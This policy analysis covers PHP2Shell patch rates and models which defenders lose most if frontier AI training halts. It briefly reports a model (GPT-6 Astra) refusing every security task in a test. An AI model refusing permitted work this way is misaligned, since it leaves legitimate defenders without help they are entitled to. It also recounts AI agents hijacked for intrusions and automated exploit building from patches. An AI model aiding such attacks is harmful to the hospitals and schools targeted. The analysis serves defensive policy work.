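The counts by Censys cover a much larger population. On the morning of 26 October, five days after the release, Censys could read the version number of about 43 million PHP services (programs that answer requests from the internet). IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives the breakdown:

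| PHP version | Official fix | Services on the fixed version, 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 (newest) | Yes | Nearly 75% |
| 8.4 | Yes | About 64% |
| 8.3 | Yes | Just under half |
| 8.2 | Yes | Just under half |
| 7.4, 8.0, 8.1 | Source code only | Not measurable from version numbers |
| 7.3 and older | None | Not measurable from version numbers |

About 24 million services ran version 8.1 or older, for which the PHP project no longer issues releases. The developers published source code with the fix for three of these versions, but an administrator would have to build PHP from it, which few small organisations can do. The most common version on the internet was 7.4.33, with 6.7 million services.

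Within five days, about 11 million services on supported versions had the fix and 8.8 million did not, so roughly 56% were safe. About three-quarters of all services that still looked vulnerable ran versions for which the PHP project had no finished patch, so their owners' slowness to install patches was not the immediate problem.

The surge in patching was also brief. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that about 4.3 million services moved to a fixed version on 22 October and about the same number on 23 October. By 26 October the daily figure was about 346,000. The number that looked vulnerable fell from 32.4 million that morning to about 29 million by early November. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that on 19 November more than half of the roughly 50 million servers Censys had found vulnerable still lacked the fix.

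The United States had the most vulnerable services, 10.3 million. Another 3.2 million were already fixed, so about 24% had the fix after a week. Germany had more than 4 million vulnerable services and France more than 2 million. Che reports that Japan had patched about as large a share as the United States, while China had patched only 4%. He attributes China's low share to a system that is good at collecting flaws for the state but gives ordinary administrators few reasons to fix them. That may be right, but a country where more sites run old versions would also have a low share, even if its administrators were diligent.

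These figures probably overstate the danger. Censys judges a server by the version number it reports, and Linux distributions often add a fix without changing the number. CloudLinux does the same, so a small firm whose host had repaired its old version of PHP could still be counted as vulnerable. The overstatement is probably largest among the 24 million services on old versions, where such repairs are the main way to get a fix.

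Other limits mean the true figure could be higher or lower. About 57% of all PHP services hide their version number and are missing from the percentages. Their owners may be more careful than average, since hiding the number takes a deliberate setting. A fixed server also still counts as vulnerable until the next scan, which can be days later. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 told ITPro that teams relying on outside scans got wrong answers in both directions. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* is therefore more reliable for comparing versions and days than for estimating how many servers attackers could take over.

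### Looking for hospitals, towns and small firms

Censys sorts services by country, network and PHP version but not by type of owner, so its counts don't show how hospitals, towns or small companies fared. The number of services is also a poor measure of the number of organisations, because one shared server may host the websites of hundreds of small firms, and one large company may run thousands of services.

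Among PHP addresses that reported a version, 80% at the German host Hetzner and 83% at Contabo looked vulnerable, compared with 67% at IONOS. This may be because more of the customers at Hetzner and Contabo run their own servers. The hosts may also differ in how many old versions they carry and whether their patches change the version number, so the comparison is weak evidence about customers' size.

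Hospitals and public bodies appeared in the news mostly because they took their websites offline. TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that government, healthcare and education sites across Europe shut down temporarily, including those of French public administrations, the University of Vienna and London's Metropolitan Police. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to update at once or go offline until they could, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026), and the US National Security Agency gave similar advice.

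Taking a site offline protects it until a patch is available, but only if someone sees the warning and can act on it. A ministry can do that within hours. A town with one part-time administrator might not read the warning until the following week, and a hospital might need its site for appointments. The shutdowns are evidence that some public bodies responded well, but they don't include the bodies that never noticed the warning.

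In the confirmed attacks, attackers broke into firewalls because they contained PHP. The confirmed victims were not the small websites that many people had worried about. CISA warned that PHP is often a hidden component of other software, so an organisation can run it without knowing. Hospitals and towns also buy firewalls, but the reports do not identify the owners of the 25 devices.

### Why the expected mass break-ins did not come

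Zack Whittaker, who writes a weekly security newsletter, admits he had expected a wave of mass hacking. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) gives two reasons it did not happen. The flaws were hard to exploit, and they stayed mostly secret while the largest hosting companies got the fix.

The difficulty of exploiting the flaws probably protected more servers than early patching did. If early patching had been the main protection, attackers should have broken into the tens of millions of servers that still lacked the fix. Even if backported fixes made half of those safe, millions of easy targets would have remained. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts on its decoy servers between 21 and 28 October and confirmed two successes, both from one address. Many attempts may have reached decoys that were not vulnerable, but a reliable exploit would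 have succeeded far more often.

One protection places a program's code and data at random locations in memory each time it starts. An attacker who corrupts memory must then work out where the code and data are, which is difficult from outside the machine. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security says in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) that most of the public demonstration code did not work reliably on real systems for this reason. Much of it looked AI-written to him. Kaspersky adds that success depends on how PHP was built, its memory settings and the application, so one piece of attack code cannot work everywhere. In the campaign Kaspersky reviewed, attackers selected 240 targets out of about 19,000 devices.

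Another AI-found flaw, this time in WordPress itself, suggests what happens when a flaw is easier to exploit. In July 2026 Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra check the WordPress source code. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that finding the flaw took about $25 of computing and ten hours. The model also worked out how to use it to take control of a server. Attackers were using the flaw soon after it was disclosed, according to CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks*. Defenders had found this flaw first too, but that did not protect sites that had not yet updated.

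The PHP flaws may not stay hard to exploit. The security firm VulnCheck says it built an exploit that works on several releases of PHP 8.4 with the random-memory protection switched on. Open models have so far lagged furthest behind closed ones at turning a known flaw into a reliable attack, as the browser tests with Kimi K3 showed. Attackers who get a better model next year can try again on every server that still lacks the October fix.

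### A clock for those who could not patch

From 21 October, attackers could use the patch to find the flaws, as they can with any fix, and could copy demonstrations that researchers had published. This hardly mattered for sites whose hosts patched within hours, but the disclosure created a new danger for sites on unsupported versions that nobody maintained, and gave them no protection.

How much disclosure harmed slow patchers depends on how long the flaws would otherwise have stayed secret. As far as anyone knows, the flaws had gone unexploited for 14 years. But in August three teams using AI found the same underlying mistake within a fortnight, and by 17 October somebody else was trying to exploit it. With models this capable in circulation, secrecy would probably have lasted months at most, and slow patchers lost that time when the flaws were published. Keeping the flaws secret would have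 left everyone vulnerable, including the 11 million services on supported versions that had the fix within five days.

Figures on time-to-exploit, the number of days between a patch and the first attack, can make the position of slow patchers look even worse than it is. Che cites Google's incident response team, which puts the average at minus seven days, meaning that the first attack comes a week before the patch on average. But a single very early attack can pull the average down. If attackers exploited one flaw 60 days before its patch and four others between 5 and 10 days after theirs, the average could still be minus seven. The average also leaves out flaws that no one exploited.

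The first known attempt to exploit PHP2Shell came four days before the patch, the first confirmed success three days after it, and the first report of real victims five days after. An owner who updated within two days was very probably safe. One who updated monthly was exposed for weeks and escaped mainly because the exploit was difficult.

Maintaining customers' software does not always protect them. Palo Alto Networks maintains the software on its firewalls, yet firewalls were the main confirmed victims. A hosting company can install a fix on its own servers without asking anyone, but a firewall maker has to prepare a new version and then wait for each customer to install it. The customers who gained most from the early discovery were those whose supplier ran the machine and also wrote or obtained the fix.

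In Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, Brett Goldstein, who directs a security lab at Vanderbilt University, calls the episode close to a best case. He fears that someone with a powerful open model will find the next such flaw first, and that PHP's developers won't have ten weeks to prepare. OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, AI found these flaws before attackers did, though the attempt on 17 October leaves some doubt. If Goldstein's fear came true, customers of careful hosts would lose the most, because their protection in October came from having a finished fix on the first day, while sites that nobody maintains would mainly be exposed sooner.

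New flaws keep requiring further updates. On 26 October the PHP project had to update its Windows versions again because of the flaw in Brotli, which @IT reports attackers used the same day. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* (2026) reports that fixes for all four supported versions followed on 19 November, including several for new critical flaws, some of which PHP's developers consider as dangerous as PHP2Shell. The newest version alone got fixes for 18 catalogued flaws. About half of the services on PHP 8.2 still lacked the October fix after five days. Support for that version ends on 31 December 2026, and from then on its users will also depend on a host or distributor for fixes.

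## Which defenders lose most because of the halt itself?

AI agents broke into hospitals and schools in 2026 while frontier developers were still training. In Argentina, attackers compromised at least 15 medical organisations and stole medical records from at least one, according to the Russian-language article *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026). Their agents changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked their first attempt. Seventeen minutes later they had five scrambled passwords from the server that controls the network's accounts. The security company CrowdStrike, which investigated, says such agents gain their advantage by trying known methods very fast and do not necessarily need undiscovered flaws.

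On 31 August, one operator used a few hundred agents to attack PaperCut, software that schools and offices use to manage printing. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that the agents exploited two flaws made public four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. Using a cheap open-weight model, they eventually compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The damage was often limited, and the attacker gained control of the whole network at only 12 of the organisations, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window*.

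A halt would neither have caused nor prevented the PaperCut campaign. The usual claim about who loses combines harm like this with the harm a halt adds. For example, the think tank R Street argues that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the strongest security tools, the longer they stay vulnerable, while attackers carry on. But a stronger tool helps a hospital only if somebody installs the resulting fixes.

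### Exposure with and without a halt

A simple model separates the two kinds of harm. Suppose attackers using outside models find N serious flaws a year in the software that an organisation runs. Upstream defenders find and fix a share s of them first, and the organisation installs a share q of those fixes in time. A flaw is harmless to the organisation only if both things happen, so the number of flaws that attackers can use against it is

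**E = N × (1 − s × q)**

In an invented example, N is 10 and the halt cuts s from 0.6 to 0.4. This could happen if, after the halt, a third of the flaws that attackers found required a stronger model than defenders had, while defenders still fixed 60% of the rest first.

| Flaws that attackers can use in a year | No halt (N = 10, s = 0.6) | Halt (N = 10, s = 0.4) | Halt that also slows attackers (N = 8, s = 0.4) |
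|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patcher (q = 0.9) | 4.6 | 6.4 | 5.12 |
| Slow patcher (q = 0.3) | 8.2 | 8.8 | 7.04 |

The slow patcher is in more danger in every column, but if N stays at 10, the halt adds only 0.6 flaws to its exposure, compared with 1.8 for the prompt patcher. The added exposure is N × q × the fall in s, so it is proportional to q, and an organisation that ignores most fixes loses little when there are fewer of them.

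The difference is larger if what matters is whether any break-in happens. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of using each open flaw against a given organisation. The halt then raises the prompt patcher's yearly chance of at least one break-in from 64% to 76%, and the slow patcher's from 84% to 86%.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), describes attackers behaving as this model assumes. They use zero-days on organisations that keep up with their patches, because known flaws are enough to get into the others.

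A halt might also slow attackers down, since outside developers would have fewer strong models to copy. In the last column, attackers find 8 flaws instead of 10. The slow patcher's exposure is then 7.04, down from 8.2 without a halt, while the prompt patcher is still slightly worse off. With these numbers, organisations gain from the halt if their q is below about 0.71 and lose above that. To break even, the slow patcher needs the halt to cut attackers' finds by 7%, and the prompt patcher needs a cut of 28%.

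The model leaves out phishing and stolen passwords, which a halt would affect much less. It also leaves out flaws that only defenders find. Attackers can learn about these by studying the patches, and some have automated this. According to Eurasia Review, Google found a system in November called exploit_agent that its operators had set up to compare code before and after a patch and then prepare exploits.

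If attackers build two working attacks a year in this way, the slow patcher's exposure grows by 1.4 flaws, because it misses 70% of the patches, while the prompt patcher's grows by only 0.2. If a halt led to fewer discoveries and cut the two attacks to one, the slow patcher's exposure would fall by 0.7 flaws, slightly more than the 0.6 that the halt had added.

### Counting harm instead of flaws

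A break-in at a hospital can delay treatment, while one on a town's website may only take some pages offline. Suppose the hospital break-in does five times as much harm. Multiplying each organisation's exposure by its weight gives the following:

| | q | Harm without a halt | Change if N stays at 10 | Change if N falls to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town website on a managed host | 0.9 | 4.6 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
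| Town website, patched late | 0.3 | 8.2 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Hospital computers, patched promptly | 0.9 | 23 | +9.0 | +2.6 |
| Hospital computers, patched late | 0.3 | 41 | +3.0 | −5.8 |
| Hospital scanner that nobody can patch | 0 | 50 | 0 | −10 |

By this measure, a slow hospital loses more from the halt than a well-maintained town website does (3.0 against 1.8). The website loses more per flaw, unless a hospital break-in does more than three times as much harm as a website break-in. A prompt hospital loses most of all, even though it did what security advisers recommend.

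The weight also multiplies any benefit. If the halt slows attackers enough, the slow hospital and its old scanner gain more than anyone else in the table. Hospitals therefore belong at the top or the bottom of the list of losers depending on how promptly they patch and how much the halt slows attackers.

The scanner has the highest harm in the table, assuming attackers can reach it, but it loses nothing when s falls because its owner had no fixes to install anyway. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in unmaintained products "immortal" because no patch will ever come.

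### Vendors that check their own code

Upstream defenders cannot see a small vendor's private code, so the fixed-first share for it depends on what the vendor itself does.

Suppose attackers find two flaws a year in the appointment software that 200 clinics use. The vendor checks its code with a frontier model and fixes half of these flaws before attackers can use them. It runs the software on its own servers, so every clinic gets each fix at once and q is 1. If a halt cuts the share of flaws the vendor fixes in time from 0.5 to 0.3, each clinic's exposure through this product rises from 1.0 to 1.4 flaws a year. Across the 200 clinics, that is 80 more openings for attackers each year.

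Suppose a competitor uses no AI tools and finds only a tenth of the flaws first. Its customers have an exposure of 1.8 flaws each, with or without a halt. They are in more danger than the first vendor's customers, but the halt doesn't increase that danger.

The competitor would lose something only if a stronger model would have led it to start checking its code. That is possible, but it could already do a great deal with models it can buy today. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten cheap models, five of them open-weight, on real flaws that AI systems had found earlier. Together, the models found most of the flaws again, though no single run did. Repeated runs helped, and dividing the same number of runs among different models helped more, because the models missed different flaws. The models cost between $0.03 and $1.50 per million tokens read, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview, so any of the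 ten could read 20 million tokens of code for $30 or less.

The test was easier than a vendor's real task because the benchmark supplied the files that contained the flaws. A vendor would have to search its whole program and then work out which reported flaws were real. Still, the competitor's main obstacle is probably that nobody there has set aside time for this work.

### What happens when both sides improve

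The exposure model treats N and s as separate numbers, although better AI raises both. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws. They assume that a system contains a fixed number of flaws, here called T, and that each side finds flaws at random, in proportion to its effort. If the attacker's effort is enough to find A flaws and the defender's enough to find D, the number of zero-days the attacker ends up with is

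**min(T, A) × (T − min(T, D)) / T**

The attacker's expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the chance that the defender has missed any given one. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds two at random, the attacker has 1.6 zero-days on average. The average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first, because two small random samples seldom overlap. Later the defender benefits, because it has found most of the flaws.

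Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. This amounts to assuming that the fix reaches everyone. If organisations install only a share q of the fixes, the formula for A and D no larger than T becomes A × (1 − q × D / T), which is the exposure model again with D / T in place of s. The results for a slow patcher look very different:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Exposure if every fix reaches users (q = 1) | Exposure of a slow patcher (q = 0.3) |
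|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.0 |

In this extended model, any organisation that installs fewer than half of its fixes in time, as the slow patcher does, becomes more exposed each time attackers and defenders improve equally. If a halt stopped both sides at five flaws each instead of eight, the slow patcher would be better off (4.3 instead of 6.1) and the prompt patcher worse off (2.5 instead of 1.6).

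A halt that stopped only the defenders would raise the prompt patcher's exposure far more than the slow patcher's. If defenders stayed at five while attackers reached eight, the prompt patcher's exposure would be 4.0 instead of 1.6, and the slow patcher's would be 6.8 instead of 6.1.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers as gathering around a flaw for as long as it stays open. In this model, the expected number of attacks remains finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and patching. As a rough example, if the number of attackers using a flaw grows by 10% a day and defenders close 5% of the open flaws each day, the expected number of attacks grows by about 4.5% a day. If defenders close 10% a day, it shrinks by 1% a day. Real attackers are limited in number, so the total would not become infinite, but better discovery cannot make up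 for patching that is too slow.

Defenders' losses in a halt also depend on how close they are to running out of flaws. The number of flaws within reach seems to grow as models improve, which weakens the assumption of a fixed T and makes the last row of the table a distant prospect. LWN's *Firefox* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and that the browser's developers wrote that they had found no kind of flaw that people could discover and the model could not. But GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 serious flaws in the same browser, so either Mythos had missed many, or the developers had added new ones, or both.

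### How often two parties find the same flaw

Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that defenders do better when they and attackers tend to find the same flaws. Two studies from 2017 measured this overlap, before current AI models existed.

Ablon and Bogart obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. The figure was under 1% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public researchers look for different flaws and use different methods.

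Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that the study counted only flaws that became public. According to The Intercept (2017), critics of government stockpiles worry more about other states and criminals who secretly hold the same flaws. This gap is serious for deciding whether a government should keep a flaw secret. It matters less for s, which depends on how often people who report flaws find the ones that secret holders already have, because the study measured almost exactly that.

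*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often two parties reported the same flaw in widely used software. Among more than 2,600 flaws, the rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, though the Android data covered only 2016 and 2017. For both products, more than 60% of the repeat finds came within a month of the first. These figures are from a revised edition. The original edition put the rate at 15% to 20%, partly because it included duplicates generated by Google's own testing software. The study measures overlap among people who report flaws, so it may overstate how often they find flaws that attackers have.

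If s were still around 0.06, a halt would hardly matter. Halving s would add less than 0.3 flaws a year to the prompt patcher's exposure and less than 0.1 to the slow patcher's.

AI has probably made it much more common for separate groups to find the same flaws. Clemens Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reported on a security mailing list that several independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during the embargo, when those who know of a flaw keep it secret while someone prepares a fix. Similarly, in the PHP case, three teams found the same underlying mistake within a fortnight.

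The best figures come from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), which ran 24 combinations of models and settings twice each on the same code. Together, the runs found 265 confirmed security flaws. GLM-5.3 found the most, with 160 (60%). Only 38 flaws (14%) were found by just one model. An average run missed between 9% and 32% of the flaws that the same model found over two runs.

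The overlap between real attackers and defenders is probably lower than in this test, because all the models searched the same code with the same software. But the result makes an s of 0.6 believable for code that defenders actually search. It also suggests that defenders could limit the damage from a halt by running several existing models many times, which could find flaws that one run of the best model would miss. This would not find the flaws that only a stronger outside model can detect.

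Backlogs like those of the Glasswing vendors would also delay the damage from a halt. Aspen Digital describes Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which turned up 1,587 confirmed serious flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 of them, and the maintainers had patched 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not design fixes fast enough. If training had stopped that day, these projects would still have had more than 1,500 confirmed serious flaws to fix.

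### Would later models have done the work?

The best argument that the weakest defenders lose most concerns q. The analysis above assumes that the slow patcher stays slow, but without a halt, later models might have installed its patches, watched its network and responded to intruders, jobs it cannot afford to hire people for.

Andrew Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to take on many tasks that overwhelm defenders, such as installing updates faster, cleaning up old code and identifying the devices on a network. CSIS recommends that every organisation eventually have AI-based defences that watch for attacks and repair weaknesses before attackers can use them. A town with one part-time administrator has more to gain from such tools than a large bank, whose staff already do much of this work around the clock.

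In the exposure model, suppose continued progress would have raised the slow patcher's q from 0.3 to 0.8. Its exposure would then have been 5.2 flaws without a halt. With a halt, q stays at 0.3 and s is 0.4, so its exposure is 8.8. The halt adds 3.6 flaws, twice what it adds for the prompt patcher. Even if attackers slow down to N = 8, the halt adds 1.84 flaws for the slow patcher and 0.52 for the prompt patcher. The slow patcher loses more than the prompt patcher if, without the halt, AI would have raised its q above about 0.5 (or above about 0.58 if attackers slow down).

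So the case depends on whether later models would have raised q this much, and whether existing ones can do the same job.

Existing models can already write many patches. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in contests where each side defended its own server while attacking the other's. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, and the attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time. But the defenders' advantage disappeared when they also had to keep their services running and block every intrusion. A hospital has to be sure its services will keep running before it lets an agent change anything.

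Reliability is therefore the main obstacle. An article in Lawfare points out that a bad patch can cause more trouble than the flaw it was meant to fix, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did at airports in 2024, and that frontier AI is so far much better at finding flaws than at developing patches. Lohn argues that attackers benefit from original ideas and can tolerate mistakes, while defenders need an AI that does simple things correctly every time, and that developers get more credit for novelty than for reliability.

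Later models might well have fixed this. The best evidence is that GPT-6 Cyber kept to its approved targets far more consistently than its predecessor from the same year. But some obstacles are outside the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools partly because there are no standard ways of checking their quality, a problem attackers do not have. Lohn recommends funding "live patching", which updates a system without restarting it. People could develop both standard quality checks and live patching during a halt.

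*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of existing models, citing tests in which AI agents defending a system cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. A smaller model that an organisation could run on its own computers defended as well as a frontier model. This would be good news for small vendors and hospitals during a halt, but the smaller model belongs to a security company with an interest in the result, and the tests took place in simulated settings.

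Responding to an intruder may also take longer than detecting one. In September attackers used two zero-days to enter a ticket system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, and AI agents then took over the attack. Staff noticed within 19 minutes but needed 19 hours to prepare a first response and another 9 hours to contain the attack, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*. The institute's members are security specialists. An agent with permission to disconnect a machine might have shortened the delay, and granting that permission does not require a stronger model.

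Better models have not made organisations patch faster so far. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that the median time to finish installing a patch rose from 32 to 43 days, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. The data are from 2025, so they predate this year's strongest models. The slowdown may also reflect a growing number of patches to install, and AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities would add more.

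*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that under-resourced bodies with old software cannot easily absorb AI defences, so weak organisations would also be among the last to benefit from them. For a halt of a year or two, the argument that the weakest lose most looks weak to moderate, because slow adopters would spend most of that time catching up with existing models. The argument would be much stronger for a five-year halt, because agents that patch software safely without supervision might otherwise have reached the ordinary security products a town uses by then.

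Some equipment would gain nothing even then. A hospital with an infusion pump that the manufacturer no longer updates may need money for a new pump more than it needs AI.

### The case for wide access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Joshua Saxe argues that restricting AI makes everyone less safe. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation without AI, so they gain less from it. Attackers can also train open-weight models further for hacking, and they have reason to avoid closed ones, whose developers watch for abuse.

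He concludes that developers should offer their strongest closed models widely, with monitoring, and that American companies should also release stronger open-weight models. He thinks it is more dangerous for democracies' computers to run on Chinese models than for attackers to get somewhat better tools.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe compares the debate with earlier ones over hacking tools such as Metasploit and Kali Linux. People feared those tools would help criminals, but he thinks they helped defenders more. He says he would support locking down a frontier model if the evidence called for it.

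Later evidence has weakened some of these claims. In July he wrote that the sky was not falling and that AI mostly strengthened existing tactics. CrowdStrike has since recorded three times as many intrusions involving AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, though better detection may explain part of the increase. It also caught four groups using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including the one the Argentine attackers belonged to, so monitoring did not keep criminals off a closed model. But the PaperCut and Argentine campaigns still relied largely on known methods, as he would have predicted.

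Saxe argues against limits on access, and a halt that leaves existing models available is compatible with much of what he wants. He thinks defenders should use AI to fix old problems, such as login pages that anyone can reach, accounts without two-factor authentication, outdated software, users with too many permissions, and networks where an intruder can move anywhere. Under-resourced defenders have many of these problems and do not need a newer model to fix them. If he is right about priorities, a halt would harm these organisations less than losing access to the models they could use now.

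His argument is stronger for upstream defenders, who would use a better model to check software before release. A halt would take that model away while attackers got theirs from elsewhere.

### Does a halt protect the weak by slowing attackers?

The opposite view is that weak defenders gain from a halt because it also slows attackers' improvement. Murphy and Stone argue that attackers have long lacked people rather than flaws to exploit. If a halt delayed better and cheaper agents, it would take longer for attackers to be able to afford to target everyone.

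A halt could limit what attackers can do. Compliant developers would not train the next Claude or ChatGPT, which some criminals would have found a way to misuse, and developers outside the halt would have fewer new models to copy.

But the attackers already have good enough tools for this purpose. The PaperCut operator used a cheap open-weight model, which would stay in circulation during a halt. Further progress would mostly help attackers against better-protected targets, or let them run the same attack more cheaply and reliably. So the benefit to slow patchers is probably small too, though nobody has measured how much a halt would reduce N. In the model, a 7% cut in N is enough for the slow patcher to come out ahead, so even a small benefit could outweigh the small loss.

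### Ranking the losers

If the halt lasts a year or two, leaves existing models in use and only modestly slows attackers, the halt itself probably harms defenders in the order below. The ranking is by added harm per organisation, not total harm.

| Rank | Who | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospitals and utilities that patch promptly | They rely on upstream fixes, and each break-in does great harm |
| 2 | Small vendors that already check private code with frontier models, and their customers | They lose part of their own ability to find flaws first, in addition to upstream fixes |
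| 3 | Ordinary organisations with prompt updates, including small ones on managed hosting | They rely on upstream fixes, but a break-in usually does less harm |
| 4 | Towns, schools and small firms that patch late | They already miss most fixes, and slower attackers may make up for the loss |
| 5 | Abandoned websites and equipment that nobody can patch | They had no fixes to lose |

Slow and unpatched systems rank near the top by total harm, and hospitals' old equipment is the worst case. The common claim is therefore partly right about hospitals and mostly wrong about towns that patch late. Whether it is right about small vendors depends on whether they use the tools at all. The table omits large software companies and open-source maintainers because, although they lose the better model first, they pass most of the harm on to those who run their software.

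The least certain part of this ranking is the placement of ranks 1 to 3 above rank 4. A slow town would rank first among the ordinary organisations if continued training would soon have produced an agent that could patch the town's systems unattended, and the town's provider would have installed one. Organisations that patch promptly would lose much less if defenders had a long backlog of known flaws to fix, as maintainers did in May, because s would then fall late in the halt or not at all.

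A covert program would also change the ranking. For flaws that only its model could find, s would be close to zero, and the program's owner would want to keep those flaws secret. A government would probably save them for valuable, well-patched targets such as ministries, banks and large hospitals. Small organisations would mostly be safe from the program unless they supplied software to a target worth attacking.

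## What could an agreement do for the defenders who lose?

An agreement could pay organisations to patch faster, but this would not make up for the protection that those that already patch well would lose in a halt. In the exposure model, an organisation's protection depends on s × q, the fixed-first share multiplied by the installation rate. If a halt cuts s from 0.6 to 0.4, an organisation needs 1.5 times its old q to be as safe as before. A slow patcher could raise q from 0.3 to 0.45, but a prompt patcher would have to raise it from 0.9 to 1.35, which is impossible because q cannot exceed 1.

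The table uses the same invented numbers, with attackers finding ten flaws a year.

| Flaws that attackers can use in a year | No halt | Halt without help | Halt, s raised to 0.5 | Halt, every fix installed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patcher (q = 0.9) | 4.6 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Slow patcher (q = 0.3) | 8.2 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Machine that nobody can patch (q = 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.0, if a new machine replaces it |

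The hospitals and vendors that lose most from the halt need more fixes from upstream. Towns that patch late and hospitals with old equipment lose little from the halt, but they gain most from help with patching. An agreement that only compensated defenders for the halt would leave out this second group, which is in the most danger.

Any help has to reach organisations with no security staff. A town with one part-time administrator may never use a free account on an AI model or read a warning in time, but it can benefit from an update that somebody else installs.

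### Keeping existing models available

Existing models would stay in use during a halt, but developers would have no obligation to keep running them or to keep prices down. A halted company would lose the growth its investors had paid for, so it might raise prices or drop money-losing programs, such as subsidised access for open-source maintainers. Governments can also cut access, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June. An agreement could require compliant developers to run their best models for named groups at a capped price, and require governments to exempt those groups from any suspension.

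This would prevent any fall in s beyond what the halt itself causes. It would help small organisations only indirectly, so the groups to name are those that do security work for others, including open-source maintainers, companies that write software for clinics and towns, contractors that look after small firms' computers, hosting companies, and national response centres, which are government teams that warn organisations about attacks and help them recover.

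The cost looks modest, and developers would bear most of it. One review with Mythos Preview costs $750, as calculated earlier, so four reviews a year for 10,000 small vendors would cost $30 million. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge to under-resourced defenders is far larger, but it is voluntary and could be withdrawn.

The duty would fail if it were worded vaguely, because a developer could comply by offering a version that refuses most security work, much as GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused every task in one of OpenAI's own tests. The agreement would have to state what the tool must be able to do, such as confirm that a suspected flaw in the customer's own code is real, and let outside testers check that it can.

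An agreement would also need a plan for the models of developers that go out of business. Another company could take over a model, but every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them, and a covert program would want a stolen copy more than anything else.

### A shared service that scans and repairs code

A shared service could run several existing models repeatedly on the code of small vendors and volunteer projects that have no time to do it themselves. CSIS recommends something similar for open-source software, with a new or existing nonprofit pooling technical knowledge and providing continuing funds while leaving projects independent. CSIS also wants technology companies to release some of their own security tools as open source.

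The service would have to repair flaws as well as find them, since maintainers have already asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Labour would be the main cost. Suppose the service finds ten suspected flaws a year at each of 10,000 vendors, and an engineer who costs $1,000 a day takes two days to check and patch each one. That comes to $200 million a year, nearly seven times the $30 million for the model. The numbers are invented, but Patch the Planet got only about one accepted fix from every six findings, so checking is a large job. Funders should judge the service by how many fixes reach users.

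Such a service would raise s directly, including for private code, which volunteers cannot see. It passes the staffing test when the vendor runs the software itself or the software updates automatically. If the vendor sends out a file for each clinic to install, the benefit depends on each clinic's q.

Building trust in the service would be harder than funding it. It would hold private code from thousands of companies and a list of unrepaired flaws, so intelligence agencies would want to break into it. Countries in the agreement would also hesitate to share that list with each other, especially since China already requires companies to report flaws to its government within two days. A more practical arrangement would have an international body scan only open-source code, which anyone can read, while national services handle private code with money from a common fund.

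Governments might also keep some of the flaws for spying. CSIS recommends that US agencies keep none of the zero-days they find while reviewing new models before release, because it expects foreign competitors to find the same flaws within a few months. Vendors would be more willing to hand over their code if the same rule covered a scanning service. But outsiders would struggle to check whether an agency had followed the rule.

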